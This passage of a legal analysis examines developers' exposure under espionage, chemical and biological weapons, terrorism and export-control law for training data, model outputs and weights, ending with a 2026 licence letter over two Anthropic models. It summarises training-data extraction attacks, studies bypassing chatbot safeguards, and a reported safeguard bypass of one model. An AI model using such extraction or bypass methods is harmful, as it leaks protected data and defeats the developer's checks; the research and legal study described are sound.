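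Ellis's reading would protect a developer that didn't know its corpus contained leaked classified documents. It offers less protection to a developer that recognised one, because he applied the extra bad-faith requirement only to information that isn't in a document, such as a remembered conversation, and a corpus holds files.

In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call between two teachers' union negotiators. The host had played no part in the recording, and the Court protected him because he had obtained the tape lawfully and it concerned a matter of public importance. The case somewhat helps a developer that scrapes leaked documents, since the developer plays no part in the leaks. But the government has a much stronger interest in keeping a weapon's design secret than in protecting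 the privacy of a phone call, and the case was about a deliberate broadcast rather than keeping a file on a server.

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in June 2024 to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. The judge sentenced him to the roughly five years he had already served in a British prison. His plea shows that the government will use the Espionage Act against a publisher who never worked for it. However, it set no precedent on whether publication alone is a crime, because no court tested the charge at trial and because prosecutors said he had encouraged the army analyst Chelsea Manning to supply the files, which a developer running a crawler does not do. The plea agreement also required Assange to return or destroy unpublished material under his control, but it did not require him to recall what he had already published,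 which would have been impossible.

### Can a crawler act wilfully?

A court would ask what the company's employees knew and intended, because a crawler has no state of mind. If they told the program to copy billions of pages and none of them knew that one page was a classified weapons report, nobody wilfully kept it. If an engineer had instead added a known archive of leaked files to the crawl list, the company would have chosen the material knowing what it was, and automation would be a weak defence.

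The company can also learn later that its corpus contains classified documents. Suppose a labeller opens a file, sees a "SECRET" marking and a plausible description of a missile's guidance system, and tells her manager. If the company then decides to keep the file, prosecutors can begin to build a retention case. If the manager emails the file to ten colleagues for their opinion, prosecutors may also have a communication case, because none of those colleagues is entitled to receive it.

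A government notice would further strengthen the case against the company. Once the Justice Department has identified a particular document and asked for its return, the company can't easily claim that it thought the document was fake or harmless. A vague warning that the corpus "contains classified material" would strengthen the case much less, because the company wouldn't know what to remove. But deliberately avoiding a search after such a warning could count against the company, since courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

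The government may be reluctant to send a precise notice, because doing so would confirm that the document is genuine. A developer is therefore more likely to hear about the document from a journalist or an outside researcher, who can describe the file but can't say whether it is still classified.

Section 793(e) punishes someone who retains the document "and fails to deliver it" to an entitled official. A developer that deleted the file as soon as it recognised it would have a good argument that it hadn't retained anything. Once investigators have asked about the file, deleting it could look like destroying evidence, so it is safer to secure it and have a lawyer call the government. The U.S. Code gives prosecutors ten years to bring a charge under section 793, which is longer than most models stay in use.

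### Cleaning up a spill

Agencies call it a spill when classified data reaches a computer system that isn't approved for it. Staff work out what the data is and where it went, isolate the affected machines, and delete the files. They then sanitise the storage by overwriting it or, if that isn't enough, destroying the drive. They also trace backups and emails that may hold copies.

A developer could follow most of these steps for the corpus, including the original download and any copies sent to contractors. The model's weights are much harder to clean, because one document's influence is generally spread across many weights. Overwriting all the weights would destroy the model, and the developer may already have made other versions of it or let the public download it. The developer might also be trying to remove information the weights don't contain, since not every document leaves a recoverable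 trace.

ISOO (2026) issued guidance on 30 March that forbids agency staff to enter classified information into AI systems that are connected to the internet or that the government hasn't accredited for it. The guidance describes one type of system that learns from "public web data" without passing on what its users type. It presents this as a way to protect users' information, and doesn't mention that the web data might already contain leaked secrets. ISOO's list of notices includes one from 2023 on classified records found outside government control, but none devoted to models trained on such records.

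Even unclassified files can be hard to retrieve once someone uploads them to a chatbot. ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT* reports that the acting head of the US government's cybersecurity agency uploaded contracting files, none of which were classified, according to an internal review. A security analyst told ITPro that there is often no clear way to get such data back or to know where it may turn up next.

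The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a proposal to train copies of commercial models inside accredited data centres, where company staff would need clearances to see the data. Because the whole model would stay in a secure place, nobody would have to separate the secrets from its weights, but this wouldn't help a developer that has already put its model on the market.

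Such a developer has roughly these choices:

| Method | What it removes | What may remain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the document | The file, and its effect on future models | Whatever the current model learned | Finding every copy and quotation |
| Retrain without it | The document's direct effect on the model | Anything learned from copies the developer missed | A large model can cost many millions of dollars to train |
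| Unlearning (further training or editing to make the model forget) | Ideally, the model's ability to reproduce the document | Traces that further training or clever questions can recover | Proving that it worked |

Retraining may take relatively little compute if the document came late in the training run. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and a developer that logged the order of its data could restart from the last copy saved before the model trained on the document. Few developers would do even this for a single page unless it was very dangerous or the government insisted.

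Unlearning is the most tempting option because it keeps the model, but checking that the model had forgotten a leaked document would require a copy of the document, which the Espionage Act gives the developer a reason not to keep. *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (2025) reports that its method, Sani, quickly removes memorised sensitive information without making the model worse at generating text. One proposed use is for a hospital that has trained a model on its own records and wants to share the model with other hospitals. The hospital can check the result against those records because it is allowed to keep them.

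The government would also need to know how much a model must forget. *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* cites a European Data Protection Board opinion that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of its repeating that data is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. US classification rules set no comparable threshold for models. If officials borrowed this one, they would have to consider foreign intelligence services, which can try much harder than an ordinary user to extract the data, so an unlearning method adequate for hospital records might not be adequate for classified documents.

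### Users with security clearances

People with clearances must keep protecting classified information after it leaks. In 2010, after a large leak of diplomatic cables, the White House budget office told agencies to remind staff and contractors that the cables were still classified and that they shouldn't read them on unclassified computers without authorisation.

An official can obey that instruction by staying away from certain websites, but she can't know in advance what a chatbot's answer will contain. Suppose she asks an ordinary question about missile defence on her unclassified office computer, and the answer repeats a passage from a leaked report. She hasn't wilfully done anything wrong, but there may now be classified information on a computer that isn't approved for it. The passage has no classification marking, so she may recognise it only if she has seen the report at work.

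She should then tell her security officer through an approved channel, without pasting the passage into an email or asking the chatbot where it came from. Pasting it back into the chatbot would break the ISOO rule against entering classified information. Reporting an answer also confirms that it is accurate, so the report may have to be classified. An agency could handle this occasionally, but if a popular model often gave such answers, the agency would be constantly wiping computers and would find it easier to stop using the model. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) covers administrative penalties as well as criminal ones, so an employee who ignored the problem could be penalized without being charged.

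At AI companies that do classified work for the government, a cleared engineer is well placed to recognise a genuine secret in the corpus, but she isn't allowed to handle it on the company's ordinary computers or tell an uncleared colleague why the file has to be removed. A company that wants cleared staff to help search its corpus would have to agree with the government beforehand on where they may read suspicious files and whom they should tell.

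## Do the chemical and biological weapons conventions reach text?

The chemical and biological weapons conventions bind only governments, and they do not prohibit writing about the weapons they ban. The duties of a developer whose corpus includes text about nerve agents or dangerous viruses come from the national laws that implement the treaties. American law mostly does not restrict possession of such text, but it punishes people who knowingly help a weapons project. British terrorism law is stricter and can make merely possessing the text a crime.

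### What governments promised

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) entered into force in 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Article I commits each state never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins if their kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery, but a laboratory manual does not fall into any of these categories.

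Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention comes closer to covering text. It forbids states to transfer the banned items to anyone, or "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" other states, groups of states or international organisations to make or acquire them. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 is broader, because Article I(1)(d) forbids a state ever to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits.

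Instructions are a form of help, so "in any way" plausibly includes them. A government would probably break the CWC if it gave a foreign army a manual for making nerve agent, or trained a model to give that army the same help, even if it never shipped any chemicals. A private developer isn't a party to either treaty.

Article X of the BWC also limits how broadly governments can interpret assistance. It requires them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of biological technology for peaceful purposes. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations*, sees a clear tension between this article and Article III. A state that treated every paper on a dangerous pathogen as help for weapons makers would have trouble complying with Article X.

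### How the promises reach companies

Article IV of the BWC requires each state to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" what Article I bans, anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The article doesn't mention the assistance clause, although review conferences have asked governments to cover the convention's other prohibitions too.

The CWC is more demanding. *Article VII*, in the treaty text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), requires each state to prohibit "natural and legal persons", which includes companies, from doing what the treaty forbids states to do. The state must enact criminal penalties and also apply them to its own nationals abroad. But according to OPCW guidance, the convention "is not self-executing", so a developer can't violate it directly.

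Governments have done this in different ways. *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), reproduces Article I in full, including "assist, encourage or induce". The US Congress wrote its own offence and left out "encourage".

A government could argue that filtering training data is one of the "necessary measures" in Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, since a duty to "prevent" weapons goes further than a duty to punish people who make them. If it thought language models made biological weapons much easier to build, it could pass a filtering law and cite the convention. But Article IV leaves the choice of measures to each state and does not mention training data. Researchers have experimented with filtering biological text, but neither convention required them to.

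UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, comes closer to covering text than either treaty. It requires all states, including those that never joined the conventions, to prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control "related materials". The resolution defines these materials to include technology covered by treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists.

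Governments must control some weapons information, but mainly through export-control lists, which have exemptions for public material. The resolution doesn't specify which pages a developer must remove, and it imposes no penalty for keeping them.

### The American offences

Congress implemented the BWC in 1989. The main offence is now section 175 of the federal criminal code. Kanetake's *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security* summarises it as knowingly developing, transferring or possessing a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. Section 175 also punishes anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so.

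The definitions cover organisms, their components, toxins and devices. A file containing a virus's genetic sequence only describes a component, so storing the file isn't possession of a biological agent. Giving it to an organisation knowing that its members want to build a weapon could be criminal assistance.

Section 229, the chemical weapons offence, has a wider rule on assistance. It forbids anyone to knowingly make, have or use a chemical weapon, or to "assist or induce, in any way, any person" to do so. The statute defines a chemical weapon to include any toxic chemical that someone intends for a purpose the treaty doesn't allow. Read literally, that definition could cover a household cleaner used to hurt a neighbour.

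In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected that reading. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison.

The Supreme Court set the conviction aside. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that Congress hadn't clearly said the statute covered purely local crimes of this kind, which states normally prosecute. The other three agreed with the result but thought that the statute did cover Bond's conduct and that Congress had no power to extend it that far.

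*Bond* also limits the assistance offence, because assistance requires an underlying violation. A model that told someone how to irritate a neighbour's skin would probably not expose its developer to liability under section 229, although state law might apply. The decision gives much less protection to a developer whose model helps with an assassination or a terrorist attack, crimes the Court distinguished from Bond's.

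The American law most directly concerned with text is section 842(p), which Congress passed in 1999. It covers information about making or using explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, including chemical and biological weapons. It has two offences, each with a maximum of 20 years in prison:

- distributing the information, to anyone, with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence
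- distributing the information to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime

Neither offence has an exemption for public information. In 2003 Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website, received a one-year prison sentence after pleading guilty under this law over bomb-making instructions on his site that someone else had written.

A developer that scrapes and stores the same page hasn't distributed anything. If it later publishes its whole corpus, it has distributed the page, but the developer presumably doesn't intend anyone to use the page to commit a violent crime. Without that intent, prosecutors would have to show that the developer knew what a particular recipient planned.

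It is harder to decide whether a developer knew a user's purpose when a chatbot supplies the information. Suppose a user tells the model that he wants to poison people at a railway station, and it gives him instructions. The developer has distributed information to a person who announced his intention, but probably no employee knew about the conversation. If a safety reviewer then reads it and the company lets him keep using the model, the company can no longer argue that nobody knew. A developer that reviews flagged conversations therefore needs to be able to block an account quickly.

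### Britain's offence of having the information

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information "likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism". Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant planned an attack or wanted to help anyone else carry one out, and the document's availability on the open web is not by itself a defence.

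The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, narrowed the offence in *R v G* (2009). The information must be of a kind that calls for an explanation, which excludes things like train timetables, and the defendant must have known that he had the document and what sort of information it contained. A developer who collected such a document in a general crawl would usually lack that knowledge.

A defendant can also show a "reasonable excuse". The Act lists three examples: not knowing, and having no reason to believe, that the document contained such information; working as a journalist; and academic research. Other excuses can count, but in *R v G* the Lords rejected one from a prisoner who said he had collected the material to annoy the prison staff. In 2017 a jury acquitted Joshua Walker, a former student who had kept part of *The Anarchist Cookbook* and said he had used it for a university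 role-playing game.

The first of the listed excuses depends on what counts as the "document or record in question". If each page is a separate record, a developer can say that it had no reason to suspect any particular page. That is harder to say if the whole corpus is a single record, particularly for a developer that has publicly warned that web text contains weapons information. The page-by-page reading seems better, since otherwise anyone with a large enough archive would have reason to suspect it.

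People building a filter in Britain can't claim ignorance, because they collect dangerous documents on purpose. A company isn't doing academic research in the ordinary sense, so it would probably have to argue that removing the documents from training data is a reasonable excuse. An employee who took a copy home would need a separate excuse. A prosecution would be surprising, and it would need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. Still, the company should record why it has the documents and who may read them before it starts collecting.

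### Export controls on chemical and biological information

Export control restricts chemical and biological information more directly than the treaties do. The Australia Group, an arrangement among exporting states since 1985, keeps common lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment that its members agree to control. Enemark reports that the group decided in 2002 to also control intangible transfers of information and knowledge. These commitments are informal, so each member has to put them into its own law.

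The United States does this through the EAR. Entry 1E001 on the Commerce Control List covers, among other things, technology for developing or producing listed chemicals, pathogens and toxins. Exporting the pathogen and toxin technology requires a licence for every destination, including Canada. But the entry covers only technology "required" for the listed item and doesn't apply to published information, so it excludes most of the biology in a web corpus.

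The EAR also contain "catch-all" rules, which apply to items because of how they will be used, whether or not they are on a list. Section 744.4 forbids exporting any item subject to the EAR without a licence if the exporter knows that someone will use it for chemical or biological weapons. SIPRI notes that such rules can apply to training data and models. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning here as in the EAR's ban on storing illegally exported items. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explains that exporters must resolve any "red flags" before going ahead. The Commerce Department can also require a licence by sending a company an "is informed" letter.

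Like the control list, section 744.4 doesn't cover published information, because that information isn't "subject to the EAR". Section 744.6 fills this gap by regulating what US persons do rather than the information itself. It forbids them to "support" the development, production or use of chemical or biological weapons, which includes performing any contract or service they know may assist those activities. According to CSET, this applies even if all the technology involved is published, open source or wholly foreign. "US persons" includes American companies and their foreign branches.

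The ITAR have a similar rule on "defence services", that is, helping a foreign person make or use a defence article. Some chemical and biological agents are defence articles.

| Rule | What it restricts | Knowledge of a weapons use | Help based only on public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAR technology entries, such as 1E001 | Exporting technology for listed items | Not needed | Not covered |
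| EAR section 744.4 | Exporting any item subject to the EAR for chemical or biological weapons | Needed | Not covered |
| EAR section 744.6 | Support by a US person for such weapons | Needed | Covered |
| ITAR defence services | Helping a foreign person with a defence article | Not needed for civil liability | Covered |

Suppose a foreign institute hires an American developer to collect and label several thousand published papers on toxins. Anyone may export the papers, so neither 1E001 nor section 744.4 applies to them. If the institute has ties to a weapons programme and won't say what the dataset is for, the developer may have enough warning for section 744.6 to apply to the work. A developer that scrapes the same papers for a general model, and knows nothing like this about its customers, isn't supporting a weapons programme merely because the papers are in its corpus.

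CSET also points out that these export rules don't cover activity entirely inside the United States that involves no foreign person. If an American used an American company's model to plan a domestic attack, prosecutors would have to rely on criminal statutes such as sections 175, 229 and 842(p).

### The bird flu manuscript

The best-known attempt to apply export control to a scientific text was made in the Netherlands. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as humans do, so the virus might also spread between people. Fouchier wanted to publish the work in *Science*, an American journal.

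A US advisory board on biosecurity first recommended removing some of the methods, then changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing a revised manuscript, although a third of its members still objected. H5N1 was also on the European Union's export-control list, so the Dutch government decided that sending the manuscript outside the EU would count as exporting controlled technology. Enemark calls this the first time a researcher in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a manuscript to an international journal.

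Fouchier at first said, "We will not apply for an export permit," as quoted in CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. The maximum penalty for breaking the export law was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. He then applied for a permit, and the government granted it on 27 April 2012. *Science* published the paper in June, but Erasmus went to court over whether he should have needed permission.

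EU law exempts information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research", and Fouchier claimed both exemptions. His lawyer argued that the methods were already well known and that the team only wanted to understand how the virus spreads among mammals. In September 2013 the District Court of North Holland rejected both arguments. It reasoned that preventing the spread of weapons was a priority of the EU regulation, so courts should read the exemptions narrowly.

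The court found that Fouchier had gone beyond methods already in the public domain by selecting and detailing the genetic changes that mattered. It took the journal's interest in the paper as a sign that the findings were new. It also held that the work wasn't basic research, because making an airborne virus was a practical goal, and that researchers can't decide for themselves whether their work is basic. If they could, the court said, states couldn't meet their obligations under Resolution 1540.

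The argument about the journal seems weak, since editors of a leading journal expect any paper to be new, including one on basic science. The point about selection is stronger. Enemark similarly argues that a publication assembles and explains scattered information, which can otherwise take a lot of time and skill. He also cites research finding that weapons work depends on organisation and management, which don't transfer easily, so a written method may help an attacker less than it seems.

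On 18 June 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the ruling on procedural grounds. Fouchier had asked for a permit and received one, so he had suffered no damage and the lower court shouldn't have heard the case. The appeal court didn't decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government could demand a permit.

The Dutch government nonetheless thought the litigation had vindicated its approach, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher interviewed there, said scientists generally believed they still needed a licence. Anyone who wanted to challenge the requirement would have to go to court before applying for a licence. He also thought that publishing in a Dutch journal might not formally count as an export, but that the text would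 spread worldwide so quickly that a licence might be necessary anyway. As far as he knew, neither court had addressed this.

An American researcher would have been in a better position, because the EAR treat a manuscript sent to a journal as published if the author intends publication. Writing as a Commerce Department biologist, Orr says in *How not to “run afowl” of deemed export regulations* that most published, fundamental life-science research needs no export licence. She also advises researchers to check before starting a project whether it might turn into work they won't publish.

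A developer that scrapes Fouchier's paper can treat it as public, since *Science* published it. The Dutch district court's reasoning is more relevant to the unpublished notes that a developer's specialists write while building a filter. Those notes would select and explain known methods, much as the court thought the manuscript did. The ruling was annulled and binds nobody, but a European developer would be unwise to assume that such notes are exempt just because every method in them is already public.

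Enemark proposes permits to send complete findings to a list of named recipients, as a middle option between banning publication and allowing it in full. He designed them for flu researchers, and some of their drawbacks, such as less credit for the scientist, wouldn't matter much to companies. The permits would suit developers that wanted to share with each other the examples used to build a biological filter, because developers need the details but have no reason to publish them.

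## Does export control attach to the trained model and its outputs?

Export control can apply to a model's answers, because the definitions of controlled information depend on what the information enables, regardless of who or what wrote it. It is much less certain that it applies to a model's weights because of the text used to train them. The Commerce Department has twice tried to restrict advanced models directly, through a rule in January 2025 and a letter to one company in June 2026. The rule's restrictions did not depend on the contents of the training data, and training data played no reported part in the letter.

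### Why an answer can be an export

A Just Security article on model outputs, by researchers at the Law Reform Institute, points out that the ITAR definition of technical data doesn't mention an author. A detailed schematic for a missile guidance system would therefore be technical data whether it came from a leaked file or an AI model.

The argument holds even if the schematic was never in the training corpus. Steptoe accepts that a model trained on no controlled technology could, in theory, combine general descriptions into something detailed enough to be controlled. So a developer that removed every controlled document from its corpus would make an unlicensed export less likely but couldn't rule one out.

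An export also needs an exporter. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items" abroad. The ITAR don't define the term but seem to use it in a similar sense. The institute reasons that the foreign user can't be the exporter, because the user receives the information. That leaves the company that built the model, runs it and decides who may use it as the exporter.

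An agency is unlikely to be persuaded if a developer argued that a model's answer has no exporter because nobody at the company decided to send it. Any company could then escape export control by automating its replies.

The institute limits its claim to closed models that the developer runs itself. Many people use a model through another company's product, and that company also has some control over who gets the answers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that businesses may make deemed exports if their software passes a foreign employee's requests to a controlled model.

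The developer's best defence is usually that the information was already public. If the model repeats a published paper, the exemptions for public information cover the answer as well as the paper. The institute argues that a new answer doesn't become public just because the model is open to everyone, since the model generates it in response to one person's prompt.

A chatbot's answer is clearly not in the public domain under the ITAR, because a chatbot isn't one of the listed channels. The EAR test is more open to argument. A developer might say that the information is available to the public without restriction if anyone can ask the same question and get much the same answer. But that reasoning would also cover the private advice of a consulting engineer who takes any client, which nobody would call published. If a user later posted the answer on an open website, it would probably count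 as published under the EAR from then on, but the original export would already have happened.

### What the Law Reform Institute tested

The institute also tested whether models give such answers, working with an ITAR expert who used to help the State Department decide which items its rules cover. They asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of defence article on the US Munitions List, the ITAR's list of controlled items. Every model produced information that would probably qualify as technical data in at least one category.

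The researchers asked plain questions and did not try to bypass safeguards. They cite research in which professional testers got past models' defences more than 70 per cent of the time, so a determined user would probably have obtained more.

They call the test a proof of concept. It didn't measure how often the models give controlled answers, and nobody built a way to check whether the answers were correct. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the institute keeps the categories secret to prevent anyone from using them as a guide.

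The lack of an accuracy check affects the legal conclusion as well as the assessment of danger. Technical data is information "required" to make or use a defence article, so a wrong formula doesn't qualify. The article also doesn't report whether the expert compared each answer with published sources. The test is good evidence that models write text that looks like technical data to a specialist, but weaker evidence that any of the four developers made an illegal export.

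### Recombined text and new text

Steptoe's doubts about controlling recombined public text apply directly to these answers. The firm thought such control would go well beyond existing Commerce guidance. It wrote in July 2024 that many models merely combined existing public data. It left open whether they could generate anything "truly new", and expected that question to matter more as models improved.

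Some models have since gone beyond rearranging published information, at least in computer security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists finding "zero-day" vulnerabilities, software flaws that nobody had previously identified, among the reported abilities of Anthropic's newest models. A model that describes such a flaw can't be rearranging published descriptions of it, because none exist. Steptoe's objection still applies to an answer that reorganizes ten public papers, but it doesn't help a developer whose model works out something that none of them contains.

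The developer would often struggle to tell which kind of answer it had sent. Steptoe adds that an answer might not be subject to the EAR if the model ran entirely on servers abroad and used no controlled American training data. Steptoe found no clear Commerce Department guidance on when an answer counts as American.

Even if an answer is controlled, whether it needs a licence can depend on the reader's nationality and location, and the institute notes that a chatbot user can lie about both.

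The institute concludes that developers can't reliably classify every answer as the model generates it. Blocking every technical field on the control lists would avoid that problem but ruin the model for ordinary engineers and students. The institute wants the State and Commerce Departments to focus on the most sensitive information, accept that safeguards will sometimes fail, and consider whether foreign models give the same answers. Those are sensible enforcement priorities, but developers can't rely on them unless an agency adopts them.

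### Is a model a copy of its training data?

A language model's weights are usually far smaller than its training text, so they can't store all of that text word for word, but they do store some of it. Besides the 604 passages that researchers recovered from GPT-2, Steptoe points to "divergence attacks", which make a model print its training data. In the 2023 paper it cites, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually stopped and sometimes printed memorised text instead. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200.

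Newer models can reproduce much longer texts. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta had published, had memorised the first Harry Potter book and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost entirely. They also found that the largest models they tested hadn't memorised most books. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues described extracting books from commercial chatbots. After they bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reproduced some whole books almost word for word.

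Models are much more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, and famous books appear on the web many times, in copies and quotations. A maintenance manual that one person posted on one forum is unlikely to be memorised, but it could be, since GPT-2 memorised web addresses that appeared in only one training document. Somebody would therefore have to test a particular model to find out whether it contains a particular controlled document.

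If a user could recover a weapons manual from the weights with a few prompts, sending the weights abroad would look a lot like sending the manual itself. The case for calling it an export of the manual is weaker if the model completes the text only for someone who types in the first half, because that person already has much of the information. If nobody can get the manual out, it is hard to argue that the developer exported it.

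Two trial courts ruled on a similar question in copyright cases in November 2025 and reached different results. The High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, weren't an infringing copy of its training pictures because the weights didn't store the pictures. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, which the models had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The evidence in the two cases differed, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to.

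Neither ruling binds an export-control agency, and copyright protects an author's wording, whereas export control restricts the information. A model that explained the manual correctly in its own words might carry controlled information without containing any copy of the text. A developer who searched the model's answers only for copied passages could miss that information.

Uploading a model's weights to an open website would probably end EAR control of any unclassified technology they revealed, but under the ITAR, the developer might have exported any technical data in the weights to every country at once.

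### A control that counted computing power

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling some model weights without deciding these questions. The AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security described it as a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models.

According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the entry applied to models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Exporting their weights would have required a licence for every destination, and the department planned to refuse most applications outside a list of favoured countries. It believed no existing model had reached the threshold.

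The entry left out several kinds of weights:

- weights that the developer had published
- weights of closed models built on published ones, if the extra training stayed below 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the total, whichever was higher
- weights of closed models trained with less computing power than the most powerful published model

None of these tests depended on what was in the training data. A small model fine-tuned on missile manuals would have fallen below the threshold, and a very large closed model could have needed a licence even if it had been trained only on novels and recipes. This suits a rule aimed at general capability, which usually increases with computing power, but it means that 4E091 is no evidence that the department regarded weights as a copy of their training data.

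The control on model weights barely took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department told its officials not to enforce the rule and began rescinding it. The entry stayed in the regulations until November 2026, so the control was still available when the department decided to restrict two models in June 2026, but the department used other powers.

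### The letter of 12 June

In an "is informed" letter, the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a regulation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter can be confidential. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

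On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent one to the AI company Anthropic about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
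| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence to export either model or give any foreign national access; Anthropic shuts both down for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets listed partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

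The letter restricted only foreign nationals, but they could be anywhere, including Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off Americans too because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The partial restriction therefore became a global shutdown within hours. The Law Reform Institute had predicted the difficulty of checking nationality for individual answers.

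### Was access to the model an export?

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reported Lutnick's concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. According to Mayer Brown, he cited two provisions as legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows "is informed" letters where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the emerging-technology power before.

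Both grounds had problems. The military-intelligence rule covers a specified group of countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick for his evidence, and asked whether he had followed the consultation process that the Act requires before the department names an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

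It was harder to say what Anthropic had exported, because the weights stayed on its servers while users sent prompts and received answers. Mayer Brown notes that three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of software as outside export control if the provider doesn't transfer technology or source code. The department also said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology isn't a release of it.

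The government's best argument is that a foreign laboratory might copy much of Fable 5's ability without seeing its weights, through distillation, which means training a new model on many of another model's answers. The counterargument in the Harvard Law Review is a comparison to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the EAR don't treat giving a foreign person in the United States the finished program as a deemed export. It would be odd if the chance of laborious copying mattered for a model's answers but not for a finished program.

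Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but distinguished between controlling the weights, controlling dangerous answers and controlling all access. The weights fit the law most easily, though a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Some answers might count as technology because they are necessary for developing or using controlled hacking tools. To justify blocking all foreign access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't stop those answers.

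The theory that a model's answers can be exports is stronger than the theory that access to the model is an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the reasoning in the department's cloud opinions that a company renting out computing power isn't sending the user any technology. That reasoning applies to access to a model, but not to a chatbot's answer that contains a controlled design, because the answer does send technology. However, the letter required a licence for the models themselves. It didn't mention particular answers or identify any controlled item that the models had helped someone build.

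Mayer Brown says this would be the first time the department had treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and plainly didn't refer to AI.

### Safeguards, not training data

Accounts of what prompted the letter differ, partly because several of the people giving them had a stake in the dispute. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the method had found only minor vulnerabilities and that other public models could find them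 too.

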